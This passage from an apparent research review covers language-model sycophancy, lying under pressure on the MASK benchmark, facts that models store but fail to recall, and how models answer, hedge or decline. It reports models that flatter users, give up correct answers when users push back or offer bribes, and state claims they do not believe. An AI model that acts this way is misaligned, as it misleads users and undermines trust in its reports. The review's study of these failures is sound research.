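| The user offered money for it | 33% |
| A majority endorsed it | 21% |
| The user believed it but was very unsure | 17% |
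| The user was a child, an undergraduate, a PhD or a professor, and endorsed nothing | under 1% |

The last row bears on another claim by Perez and colleagues, that models give worse answers to users who seem less educated. Such models would be underperforming for people who are less likely to notice. They tested this by putting descriptions of "very educated" or "very uneducated" users before TruthfulQA questions. But *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) repeated the comparison on several models and question sets and found no significant difference between the two kinds of user. Either description lowered accuracy by about 1% on average. Together with the low rates in the table, this suggests that who the user is matters little unless the user also favors an answer. Both newer studies used different models from the original, so the original result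 may still be right for the models it tested.

On questions of fact, larger assistants are less sycophantic. Among the post-trained models that De Marez and colleagues tested, the larger ones changed fewer right answers. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also found that larger models gave up correct answers less often, although a user's wrong opinion lowered the accuracy of every model tested. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models kept their positions longer when the user kept disagreeing.

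Base models behaved differently in the experiments by De Marez and colleagues. Larger ones favored the truth more strongly before the user said anything, but the added text moved them slightly further. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the share of answers that changed stayed about the same. This is close to what one would expect if increasing a model's size improves both its knowledge and its ability to follow hints about what comes next.

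Assistants have not become less flattering overall since 2024. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them gave users more considerations in support than in opposition, with no significant trend after 2024. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in conversations designed to bring out sycophancy. Grok 4.6 failed in 26.2% of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. Telling the models to prioritize accuracy lowered their rate of sycophancy in all eight cases, so they could do better than they did by default. But it also made most of them more likely to fail by being too cold.

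### Imitation, eagerness to please or confusion

A common explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences teaches models to please. Base models have had no such training, so if one gives in to a user, it must have learned this from ordinary text or be reacting to something simpler in the prompt. Yao and colleagues therefore compared 13 versions of open models from five families, covering the base models and each post-training stage the developers had released.

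They gave the models multiple-choice questions, with or without a sentence in favor of one option, and measured the output margin between the model's own answer and the suggested one:

margin = log *p*(own answer) − log *p*(suggested answer)

push = margin without the suggestion − margin with it

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original margin. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 10%. The margin is the natural logarithm of their ratio, or about 1.8. If post-training changes these probabilities to 98% and 0.5%, the margin grows to about 5.3. A push of 2 on both models then changes only the base model's answer. Counting changed answers alone would therefore make the post-trained model look less open to influence than it is.

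Much of the push toward a suggested answer came from the mention of its letter rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" is true whatever the answer is, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. Some of what looks like sycophancy is therefore closer to confusion, and experiments that compare a suggestion only with a plain question will overstate how much the model defers to the speaker.

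The rest was already there in the base models. They gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong, and more to an insistent user than to the professor. The researchers made ten such comparisons for each model family on four sets of questions. The base model and its released version agreed on which source got more weight in 196 of 200. A base model could have learned this ranking from text in which experts are usually right. Following an expert is often sensible, so a changed answer doesn't always mean that the model still holds the original one and is hiding it.

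When the user instead objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. All the models with post-training gave up right answers more often than their base models did, including some of the answers they had been surest of. When the user said "I think the answer is B" after the answer, the post-trained models switched on 61 to 100% of the questions they had originally got right. The same sentence placed before the question had changed their answers on only 12 to 52%. OLMo-2, an open model, gave up all of the answers it had been surest of.

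Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence would be more likely to keep its firmest answers. Qwen2.5 was more likely to keep them, but most of the other models were not. Here it is reasonable to say that the model holds one answer and states another. The contrast with base models is less certain. OLMo-2's base model stopped answering with a letter, so it could not be tested properly, and other researchers have found that base models of three to four billion parameters give way to such challenges about half the time.

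Even this compliance need not be a learned tendency to please users. In the Tülu 3 models, it was strongest after training on example conversations, and training on preferences then reduced it, though in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage. A model trained on examples of a polite assistant may give in because the assistant it imitates would. If models took bribes because training had rewarded them for pleasing users, post-training should make them take more, but De Marez and colleagues found that it changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

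Yao and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with up to 72 billion. Suggestions influenced these models about as much as the smaller ones. In this test, the suggestions came before the question and the models answered without thinking first. The test did not measure compliance in conversation, which may still depend on size.

### What models state under pressure

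The MASK benchmark applies the same design to lying. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a factual claim and two kinds of prompt. Neutral questions establish what the model believes, for example whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. A pressure prompt gives it a reason to say otherwise, such as a job that requires a misleading press statement. Ren and colleagues count a lie when the model's statement under pressure contradicts its belief, whether or not the belief is true. They credit the model with a belief only if it answers the neutral question the same way three times and, for yes-or-no claims, answers related questions consistently. Another model classifies the answers, and it agreed with human readers 86.4% of the time in a sample of 150 examples.

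In the 2025 results, lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. No model was openly honest on more than 46% of the examples, since many of the answers that weren't lies were evasive. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answers had been lies, using a question meant to take it out of its role, its reports agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of cases. This suggests that the belief was still available after the model had contradicted it.

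Scale Labs' *MASK* benchmark is better at showing that a model said something it did not believe than at showing why. About a fifth of the examples in the private part of the test ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, as in the Codex experiment but with prose instead of code. Another 27% give the model the facts privately and encourage it to tell the user a different story. Some prompts ask directly for the false claim. A model that complies may be playing a role or following instructions, and its developers may even want it to write persuasive fiction on request.

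Ren and colleagues compared 27 models, using the amount of computing spent on training as a measure of size. Models trained with more computing tended to have more accurate beliefs, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. They also tended to be less honest, with a correlation of −0.60. This is the strongest evidence in this group of experiments that larger models more often state something other than what they believe.

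The scoring may exaggerate how much less honest larger models are. The honesty score is the share of answers that are not lies, so an answer counts as honest when the model has no consistent belief. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so more of their answers can count as lies. Suppose a small and a large model each contradict half of their consistent beliefs. If the small model has such beliefs on 50% of the examples and the large one on 90%, the small model would score 75% and the large one 55%.

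GPT-4.5 is larger than GPT-4o, but in the 2025 results the two lied at almost the same rate, 43.5% and 44.5%. On the private examples, Scale Labs gives GPT-4.5 an honesty score of 56.9% and GPT-4o 60.1%, a difference within the margins of error.

Newer scores vary much more and no longer simply follow size. The highest on Scale Labs' list is 96.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking reaches 95.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 55.9% and Mistral Medium 3 only 42.6%. The forum post *smarter models lie less* compared the listed scores with three tests of ability and found correlations of 0.15, 0.47 and 0.52, though the lowest could be due to chance. The post also argues that the honesty score rewards evasion.

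*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews early results from repeating the original study on seven newer models. Most follow the old trend or fall below it, but two are much more honest than their training compute would predict and are also among the most accurate. Since models of similar ability now differ so widely in honesty, developers' post-training choices probably matter more than size. Thinking can also make a difference. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.3% without thinking and 82.1% with it.

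## Facts that are stored but not recalled

Models also get facts wrong when the question is plain and nothing in the prompt suggests a mistake. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but be unable to recall it. Calderon and colleagues compare these cases to empty shelves and lost keys. To tell the two apart, they built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each, and tested 13 models on it. Four of the models are different sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3, so Calderon and colleagues can check fairly directly whether larger models leave more of their knowledge unsaid.

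### One fact, ten questions

To test whether a model has stored where Oasis first played, the researchers have it complete the Wikipedia article and, separately, answer a direct question after the same text. Without the article, they ask the model twice, in different words, where Oasis first played, and twice which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. They also ask multiple-choice versions of these four questions.

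The model answers each question eight times, and another model grades the answers. The grade for a question *q* is:

g(*q*) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Refusals and answers that are too vague to grade don't count, so three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four uncounted ones would give a grade of 0.75. The model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. It has stored a fact if it passes *either* of the two tasks that include the article, and it knows the fact if it passes *all four* plain questions.

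Suppose a model continues the article correctly three times out of eight, but answers the question that follows it correctly seven times. It has stored the fact. Without the article, it names the club eight times for one wording and six for the other, but it names Oasis only twice for one wording and once for the other, so by this definition it doesn't know the fact. The researchers then repeat the plain questions with thinking turned on. They never use thinking in the storage tasks, because the model might work out an answer that it had not stored.

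These results place each fact in one of five profiles:

| Profile | Stored | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

If the model in the example passes all four questions once it can think, the fact is classed as recall with thinking. If it still can't name Oasis, the fact is classed as a recall failure. The last profile would apply to a model that hadn't stored the venue but inferred that a new Manchester band probably started at a well-known Manchester club.

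Calderon and colleagues use "recall failure" only for facts that thinking doesn't recover. But a model's ordinary answers also leave out the facts that it recalls only with thinking. In the rest of this section, the gap is therefore the sum of these two profiles, unless we mention thinking.

### Three measures of the gap

The one-billion-parameter Gemma had stored 15% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter one had stored 77%. The share of facts that the model had stored but could not recall even with thinking also rose, from 13% to 32%. The frontier models of early 2026 had stored nearly all the facts (98% for Gemini 3 Pro and 95% for GPT-5). But Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all facts directly and 11% even with thinking, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34% directly and 12% with thinking.

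Calderon and colleagues conclude in their summary that scaling improves what a model stores more than what it can access. Whether that is right depends on which total the gap between stored and accessible facts is measured against. The table gives the gap as a share of three different totals, calculated from the profiles they report.

| Model | Facts stored (%) | Gap, as % of all facts | Gap, as % of stored facts | Facts not known directly that the model has stored (%) |
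| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 13.5 | 94 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 32.5 | 76 | 36 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 40.2 | 63 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 40.2 | 53 | 63 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8 | 42.7 | 51 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 29.9 | 31 | 87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8 | 39.3 | 47 | 70 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 33.7 | 35 | 88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 35.5 | 39 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 46.1 | 51 | 84 |
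| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 31.1 | 32 | 92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 24.0 | 25 | 90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 25.8 | 26 | 93 |

As a share of all facts, the gap triples between the 1B and 12B Gemma models, then stays the same up to 27B. But the smallest model had stored only 14% of the facts, so its gap could hardly have been wide on this measure.

The share of stored facts that the models directly recalled rose with each increase in model size, from 6% for the 1B model to 47% for the 27B model. The real improvement is probably larger, because a small model has presumably stored mostly well-known facts, which are easier to recall, while a larger one has also stored obscure ones.

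The claim that larger models have a wider gap therefore holds only for the smaller Gemmas, and only as a share of all facts. It doesn't hold from the 27B Gemma to the companies' leading models on either measure. The companies don't publish the sizes of these models, but they sell some in a smaller and a larger version. In three of the four such pairs the larger version has the narrower gap on both measures, and in the fourth, Gemini 3, the two are about equal. (Research with probes found an average gap of 40%, but it compared how well different scores rank right answers above wrong ones, so the figures aren't comparable.)

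The last column may explain why readers have the opposite impression. The 1B Gemma has stored only 14% of the facts it fails to recall, compared with 63% for the 27B model and 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Larger models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes concern facts they have stored. A reader who notices a mistake and keeps rewording the question is therefore more likely to uncover the right answer in a large model, even though a large model leaves out a smaller part of what it has stored.

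### How much of the gap the definitions create

A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. These criteria would produce a gap between stored and known facts even if the article made no difference. For example, a model with an independent 80% chance of passing each task or question would pass at least one of the two tasks 96% of the time, but all four questions only 41% of the time.

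The rule could also produce the trends in the table. If the chance of passing rose from 10% to 60% and then to 95%, the gap as a share of all facts would rise from 19% to 73% and then fall back to 19%. The gap as a share of stored facts would fall throughout. A model that simply got better at every kind of question would show the same pattern.

A model's results on different questions about the same fact are not independent. If they were, a model that had stored as many facts as GPT-5 would know 38% of them all, but GPT-5 knows 62%. Random variation between answers is a small problem, because with eight answers per question, the share of questions that a model passes is stable to within about half a percentage point. Calderon and colleagues also compared the two wordings in 104 tests and found no significant difference.

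The direction of the question matters more. If we require GPT-5 to pass only the two questions that run in the same direction as the article, it fails on 17% of stored facts instead of 35%. The share falls from 31% to 14% for GPT-4.1 and from 26% to 13% for Gemini 3 Pro. So about half of the gap in these models comes from requiring recall in both directions, which many people who could say where Oasis first played would also fail. The other half is harder to dismiss, because the model fails a question that follows the article's order and leaves out only the surrounding text.

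That text might also give the answer away. Calderon and colleagues used a model to screen out easy cases, such as asking for an airline's country after the text has placed it in Johannesburg. Of 33,709 candidate answers, 12,031 passed three further checks, one of which rejected answers that a model could guess. The screening was not very strict, though. The instructions for that check include an example about a refurbished stadium in Athens that hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of "the first modern Olympics". They treat that answer as hard enough, but someone who knew nothing about the stadium might guess it.

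Such guessing can't explain the whole gap, because with thinking, the models can answer plain questions about many of these facts without seeing the article. GPT-5 does so for 21.5 of the 33.7 percentage points in its gap, and Gemini 3 Pro for 14.9 of 25.8. For the remaining 11 to 12% of facts, the only evidence of storage comes from the storage tasks. Running those tasks on events too recent for the model to have learned about would show how often it guesses correctly.

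Guessing also probably makes the larger models' gaps look too wide, because these models are better at using clues in the text. Correcting for it would narrow the frontier models' gaps most, which would further weaken the case that larger models have wider gaps.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Models do worse on obscure subjects partly because they fail to recall facts they have stored, though researchers have usually assumed that the models never learned those facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. GPT-5 had stored 98.4% of the popular facts and 90.7% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 77.8% of the popular ones and 52.9% of the rare ones. The difference in recall was larger than the difference in storage for every model except the three smallest Gemmas,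 which had not stored many rare facts.

Readers report that big models have unexpected knowledge of obscure topics. The strongest models store most obscure facts, and whether they recall them depends largely on how someone asks.

Reversing a question causes a similar problem. Berglund and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on a statement of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question whose answer is A, which they called the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 answered both wordings of the direct question correctly for 83% of stored facts, but both wordings of the reversed question for only 74%. Smaller models more often fail in both directions. As models grow, facts they fail only in reverse make up a larger share of their remaining errors.

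The gap between direct and reversed questions disappeared when the questions were multiple choice. GPT-5 answered 86.0% of direct questions and 90.7% of reversed ones correctly, and nine of the 13 models scored higher on reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the link in both directions and have trouble only recalling it.

The result doesn't fully support that inference. When "Oasis" is among the options, a model can work forward from Oasis to the Boardwalk, the direction it learned, without using a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. The options can also make a reversed question easier. One question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again, which the question itself rules out. The model holds the fact in some form and doesn't give it when asked in reverse, but it is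 still unclear whether it has stored a link in both directions.

### Supplying the first token

A test with a different design gives a partly independent check. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, factual questions from three English collections. They then started each model's answer with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. They excluded one-token answers because the hint would be the whole answer.

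The hint corrected 40 to 50% of the errors in all but the three weakest models, where it corrected as little as a fifth. This share did not fall as models grew to 72 billion parameters. But larger models made fewer errors to begin with, so the hint added 15 to 25 percentage points to the accuracy of the smallest model in each family and only 10 to 13 to that of the largest. As with WikiProfile, a large share of a big model's errors are on questions it could have answered correctly, but these errors make up a smaller share of all its answers than they do for a small model.

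The first token of an answer gives information about the rest, so some of these corrections may be good guesses. The hint helped more when the token was longer and less in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. But a random first token made every model perform worse, and a plausible but wrong one also did so in tests on Llama 3.1.

Sok and colleagues also looked for signs that a model recognizes the right start to an answer. In cases where the right first token was not among the model's top candidates, they compared it with an equally probable wrong token that began the same type of answer, such as another person's name. The models continued more confidently from the right token but could rarely find it by themselves. When the researchers tried different first characters and let the model choose among the results, accuracy hardly improved, because the model preferred its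 own wrong start. In these cases the model has trouble beginning the answer, which looks much more like failed recall than an attempt to hide something.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

In WikiProfile, working step by step helps models remember facts such as who wrote a book, though it is less obvious why it should help with this than with a math problem. Models trained to think recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall of stored facts by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap between them from nine points to two.

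In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how this works in three models that can answer with thinking on or off. They drew 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions, most of which need only one fact, and measured how often at least one of *k* answers was right. Thinking raised this rate at every *k*. For Qwen3-32B on one of the two question sets, it nearly doubled the share of questions that the model answered correctly at least once in many attempts. Questions labeled as needing several steps didn't clearly benefit more than simple ones, so the improvement came mainly from better recall.

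Part of the benefit of thinking doesn't depend on what the model writes. The researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Including the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. Each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it answers. On one set, however, the benefit grew only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

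With real thinking, single-attempt accuracy on nearly the same questions was 27.9% and 56.9%, so filler alone produced most of the single-attempt improvement. Over many attempts, real thinking was clearly better.

The content of a model's thinking matters because related facts can lead it to the answer. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man with thinking turned off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra, the correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues then collected the facts from its thinking, removed any that stated the answer, and gave the list to the model with thinking off. It answered correctly, but when they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both question sets, such lists restored most of the improvement from thinking over many attempts.

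The model can also make up facts while thinking, and these make wrong answers more likely. On one set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was correct, but only 26.4% were right when at least one was false. Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, which would explain some of the gap. But attempts with false facts were also wrong more often than other attempts at the same question.

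Gekhman and colleagues found that the least accurate of their three models, Qwen3-32B, gained most from thinking, and they take this to mean that less capable models have more hidden knowledge. This fits the WikiProfile results when hidden knowledge is counted as a share of stored facts. But Gekhman and colleagues measure the gain relative to the score without thinking, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts as a gain of 100%, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 20%. Weaker models will therefore tend to show larger gains even if thinking adds the same number of correct answers. Three models from two companies are also too few to show an effect of model size.

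The WikiProfile results seem to show the opposite, since thinking recovered only 4% of the gap in the smallest Gemma and 21% in the largest, well below what it recovered in GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Training may matter more than size here, because the Gemma models had no special training in thinking and Calderon and colleagues had to prompt them to reason step by step. With this prompt, the three larger Gemmas answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer questions correctly every time, which suggests that the prompt mostly made their answers more varied. Models trained to think improved on both measures.

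### Recall depends on training as well as size

Even models with such training may not use it well to recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four of these models with and without an instruction to think step by step, which such models don't need for mathematics. They conclude that the models don't reason about facts as well as they could by default, and that further training can correct this. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model can also learn to recall facts directly. The method rewards the model for its own rare right answers, so it adds no new facts and works only if the model occasionally gives the right answer.

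Training can also make recall worse. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), further training on questions from one specialist field lowered a model's score on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, from 65.0% to 44.0%. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed the same or rose slightly. Those tests cover different facts, so the scores don't prove that the model still held the facts it no longer recalled. But a loss of knowledge that large would probably have lowered those scores too.

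The 21-point fall, which came with no change in size, is more than half as large as the whole gap in GPT-5. This is a good reason to give the comparison within the Gemma family more weight than comparisons between companies, whose models differ in training as well as size.

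## When models answer, hedge or decline

A user can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model has the right one stored, but can see when a model hedges or declines. The model may say that it doesn't know, offer two possibilities, give a vaguer answer than the user asked for, or refuse. Such replies are easy to count, but the count may not reliably show how much a model doesn't know or won't tell.

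A refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. The two models therefore hold the same knowledge but decline different questions. Similarly, a model that refuses politically censored subjects may still hold the answers. Some of Fable's blocks come from classifiers that screen requests, so a refusal may not come from the model itself.

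### The same knowledge, scored two ways

Whether a model says "I don't know" also depends on a rule, though usually an unwritten one. Suppose two models have the same knowledge and accurately judge their chances of being right. On a test of 100 questions, both have a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 60% on each of another 20, and 20% on each of the last 40. One model answers every question, while the other answers only when its chance of being right is above 70%.

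| | Always answers | Answers only above 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 56 | 36 |
| Wrong | 44 | 4 |
| Declined | 0 | 60 |
| Score without a penalty | 56 | 36 |
| Score if each wrong answer costs a point | 12 | 32 |

Without a penalty, the first model seems to know far more. With one, it comes last by 20 points.

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *p* points, a model with a chance *c* of being right gains *c* − *p*(1 − *c*) points on average by answering. Answering therefore raises its expected score when *c* is above *p*/(1 + *p*). Any guess is worth making if there is no penalty, but a one-point penalty raises the cutoff to 50%. The cautious model in the example is a little too cautious for that penalty, and would gain four points by also answering the 20 questions in the middle. A cutoff of 70% is right only if a wrong answer loses about 2.3 points.

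Two models can answer the same share of questions correctly but differ widely in how often they are wrong. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about named entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each got 38.8% right. But Gemma was wrong on 58.7% and Llama on 30%, because Llama declined 31% and Gemma less than 3%. *KGHaluBench* treats the two as equally knowledgeable. Llama may know more, since it would probably have got some of the declined questions right by guessing.

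Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models still make things up because most benchmarks reward guessing. Most of the benchmarks that developers compete on give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty, and developers who train for high scores will end up with models that guess. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for made-up answers can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

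"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces the errors to the first stage of training. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper predicts that a base model will make up at least 20% of the birthdays it states. On this account, many confident wrong answers involve no hidden knowledge, because the model lacks the fact. How developers train and grade the model determines whether it says it doesn't know.

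Researchers have also started to change the reward used in training. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes training small Qwen3 models on math problems with a fixed reward for a fallback response, set at 0.4 in one experiment. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, answering has a higher expected reward than the fallback only when the chance of being right is above 40%. The paper compares this with a method that rewards both accuracy and well-judged confidence. On one set of competition problems, the second method generally improved a model's confidence estimates throughout training, but the model's accuracy peaked early and then declined.

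### Fewer non-answers, more wrong answers

The best-known evidence on how model size relates to declining comes from older models. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The largest whose size is public has 176 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers asked each question in 15 wordings and classified about 4.2 million replies as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

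Larger and more heavily post-trained models gave more correct answers. They also avoided fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. But wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance, so a larger share of these models' failures were false statements. Models did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones.

The improvement was also uneven. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions once the researchers allowed for lucky guesses. Except on easy additions and many of the anagrams, they found no level of difficulty at which models rarely erred and people reliably caught the errors.

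These results are weak evidence about whether models admit ignorance, because "avoidant" includes any output that isn't an answer. The base models mostly produced text that nobody could interpret as an answer, like the blank lines that janus found when GPT-3 failed to translate, and this is different from declining to answer. Much of the fall in avoidance therefore came from models learning to respond to the question at all. When post-trained models did avoid a question, they more often said that they didn't know. Zhou and colleagues call this a positive trend, but an inconsistent one that was too small to offset the overall fall.

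BLOOM and LLaMA models come in matched pairs, with and without post-training, which helps to separate the effect of post-training from that of size. The post-trained versions avoided answering much less often and gave wrong answers much more often. Among the base models, wrong answers also increased with training compute. Among the post-trained models, wrong answers didn't decrease with training compute, even though right answers increased.

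In the same study, GPT-3 and the LLaMA base models showed some abilities on easy questions only with carefully chosen prompts, which is a sign of hidden knowledge. Post-trained models depended less on the prompt's wording.

None of these models was trained to think before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but such examples can't show how common the failures are. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a more recent test, Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often a model gets an easy question right every time it is asked. The best model did this for 92.4% of the test, so errors on easy questions have become rarer but haven't disappeared.

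### Knowing when an answer is doubtful

Researchers at Anthropic had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion two years before Zhou and colleagues. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that larger models are well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are right.

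For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then measured the probability it assigned to that answer being true. These judgments also improved with model size, and improved further when the researchers first showed the model several of its own attempts. They then trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. This worked fairly well on familiar kinds of questions, but the predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated on new ones.

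Both findings can be true because the Anthropic researchers asked models to judge answers, while Zhou and colleagues counted what models said when nobody asked for a judgment. A model may propose an answer, give it a 30% chance of being true when asked, and still state it without a hedge in an ordinary reply. Its doubt is then a kind of hidden knowledge. A larger model could in principle be better at choosing which questions to decline and still decline fewer.

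Post-training can make a model's probabilities less trustworthy. Training on text favors accurate probabilities, so Kalai and colleagues argue that base models should be close to calibrated. Zhou and colleagues cite reports that training on human feedback ruins this calibration. But a badly calibrated model can still rank its right answers above its wrong ones. For example, a model might give its right answers a probability of 99% and its wrong ones 90%. It is far too confident in the wrong answers, but a program that withheld every answer below 95% would remove exactly those. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) found a weaker version of this pattern in a study of 14 post-trained models on five sets of multiple-choice questions.

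The evidence is less encouraging for long replies. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared models' probabilities at each position in a reply with those of a stronger model. Larger models' knowledge gap was up to seven times smaller at the start of a reply, but their replies deteriorated more as they went on. After a model made something up, its uncertainty returned to normal within one token, while the risk of further errors lasted up to 23 times longer. A common warning method, which checks whether several sampled answers agree in meaning, raised about 30% fewer alarms in this state, even though that state contained nearly four times as many fabrications.

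Chakrabarti's method uses the stronger model as the standard, so some of the disagreements may be harmless or even result from the stronger model's errors. If the result holds up, a model's uncertainty about a short answer is more useful than its uncertainty in the middle of a biography.

### Right answers behind "unsure"

If some models are too cautious, they should sometimes say "I don't know" when they could have answered correctly. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine open models with questions about general knowledge, films and books. The prompt told the models to say "unsure" if they didn't know, and gave two examples: the capital of China, answered "Beijing", and the capital of an invented country, answered "unsure".

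Tao and colleagues first looked for the right answer among the model's most probable first tokens. They counted a token as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the answer, so "ing" would match "Washington". When they checked the top 100 tokens, Llama 3 8B passed on 90.5% of the questions about the most popular general subjects, although it answered only about 10% of them correctly. The loose matching rule makes the 90.5% much weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. The researchers argue that the measure captures something real because it ranks models differently from accuracy, but the matching rule could also change the ranking.

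Their second test is more convincing. When the most probable token was uninformative, such as an empty string or the start of "unsure", they skipped to the most probable informative one and let the model continue from there. The table gives the results for the popular general subjects.

| Model | Right answers, "unsure" allowed (%) | Right answers, "unsure" removed (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
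| Llama 2 13B | 8.4 | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.0 | 18.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.8 | 13.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.2 | 23.0 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 3.9 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2 72B | 17.3 | 20.1 | 2.8 |

Llama 3 70B got twice as many questions right when it couldn't say "unsure", so its ordinary score understates how many it could have answered correctly. Mistral-7B gained only 0.2 points. As models get larger, the gain shrinks in Llama 2, triples in Llama 3, and rises and then falls in Qwen2.

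For most questions, "unsure" was probably the better reply. More than half of Llama 3 8B's replies on general subjects were uninformative, and removing that option added only 3.8 points. The method therefore recovered a correct answer for fewer than 8% of those replies. By the formula above, a model with such a small chance of being right should decline even if a wrong answer lost it only a tenth of a point.

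The prompt also influences how often a model declines. The questions and the "unsure" instruction come from *Head-to-Tail* (2023), which found that explicitly offering "unsure" as an answer significantly reduced false answers. One of the prompt's two examples also ends in "unsure", and because models continue patterns, this may make them give that answer more often. Running the test again with two answerable examples would show how many of the "unsure" answers were due to that example.

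A newer comparison is less controlled but involves much stronger models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its score, counted as right answers minus wrong answers, was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. If the two models have the same knowledge, Mythos 5 declined a fair number of questions it would have answered correctly and about as many it would have answered incorrectly. But the models may also differ in what they know.

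### What an abstention rate measures

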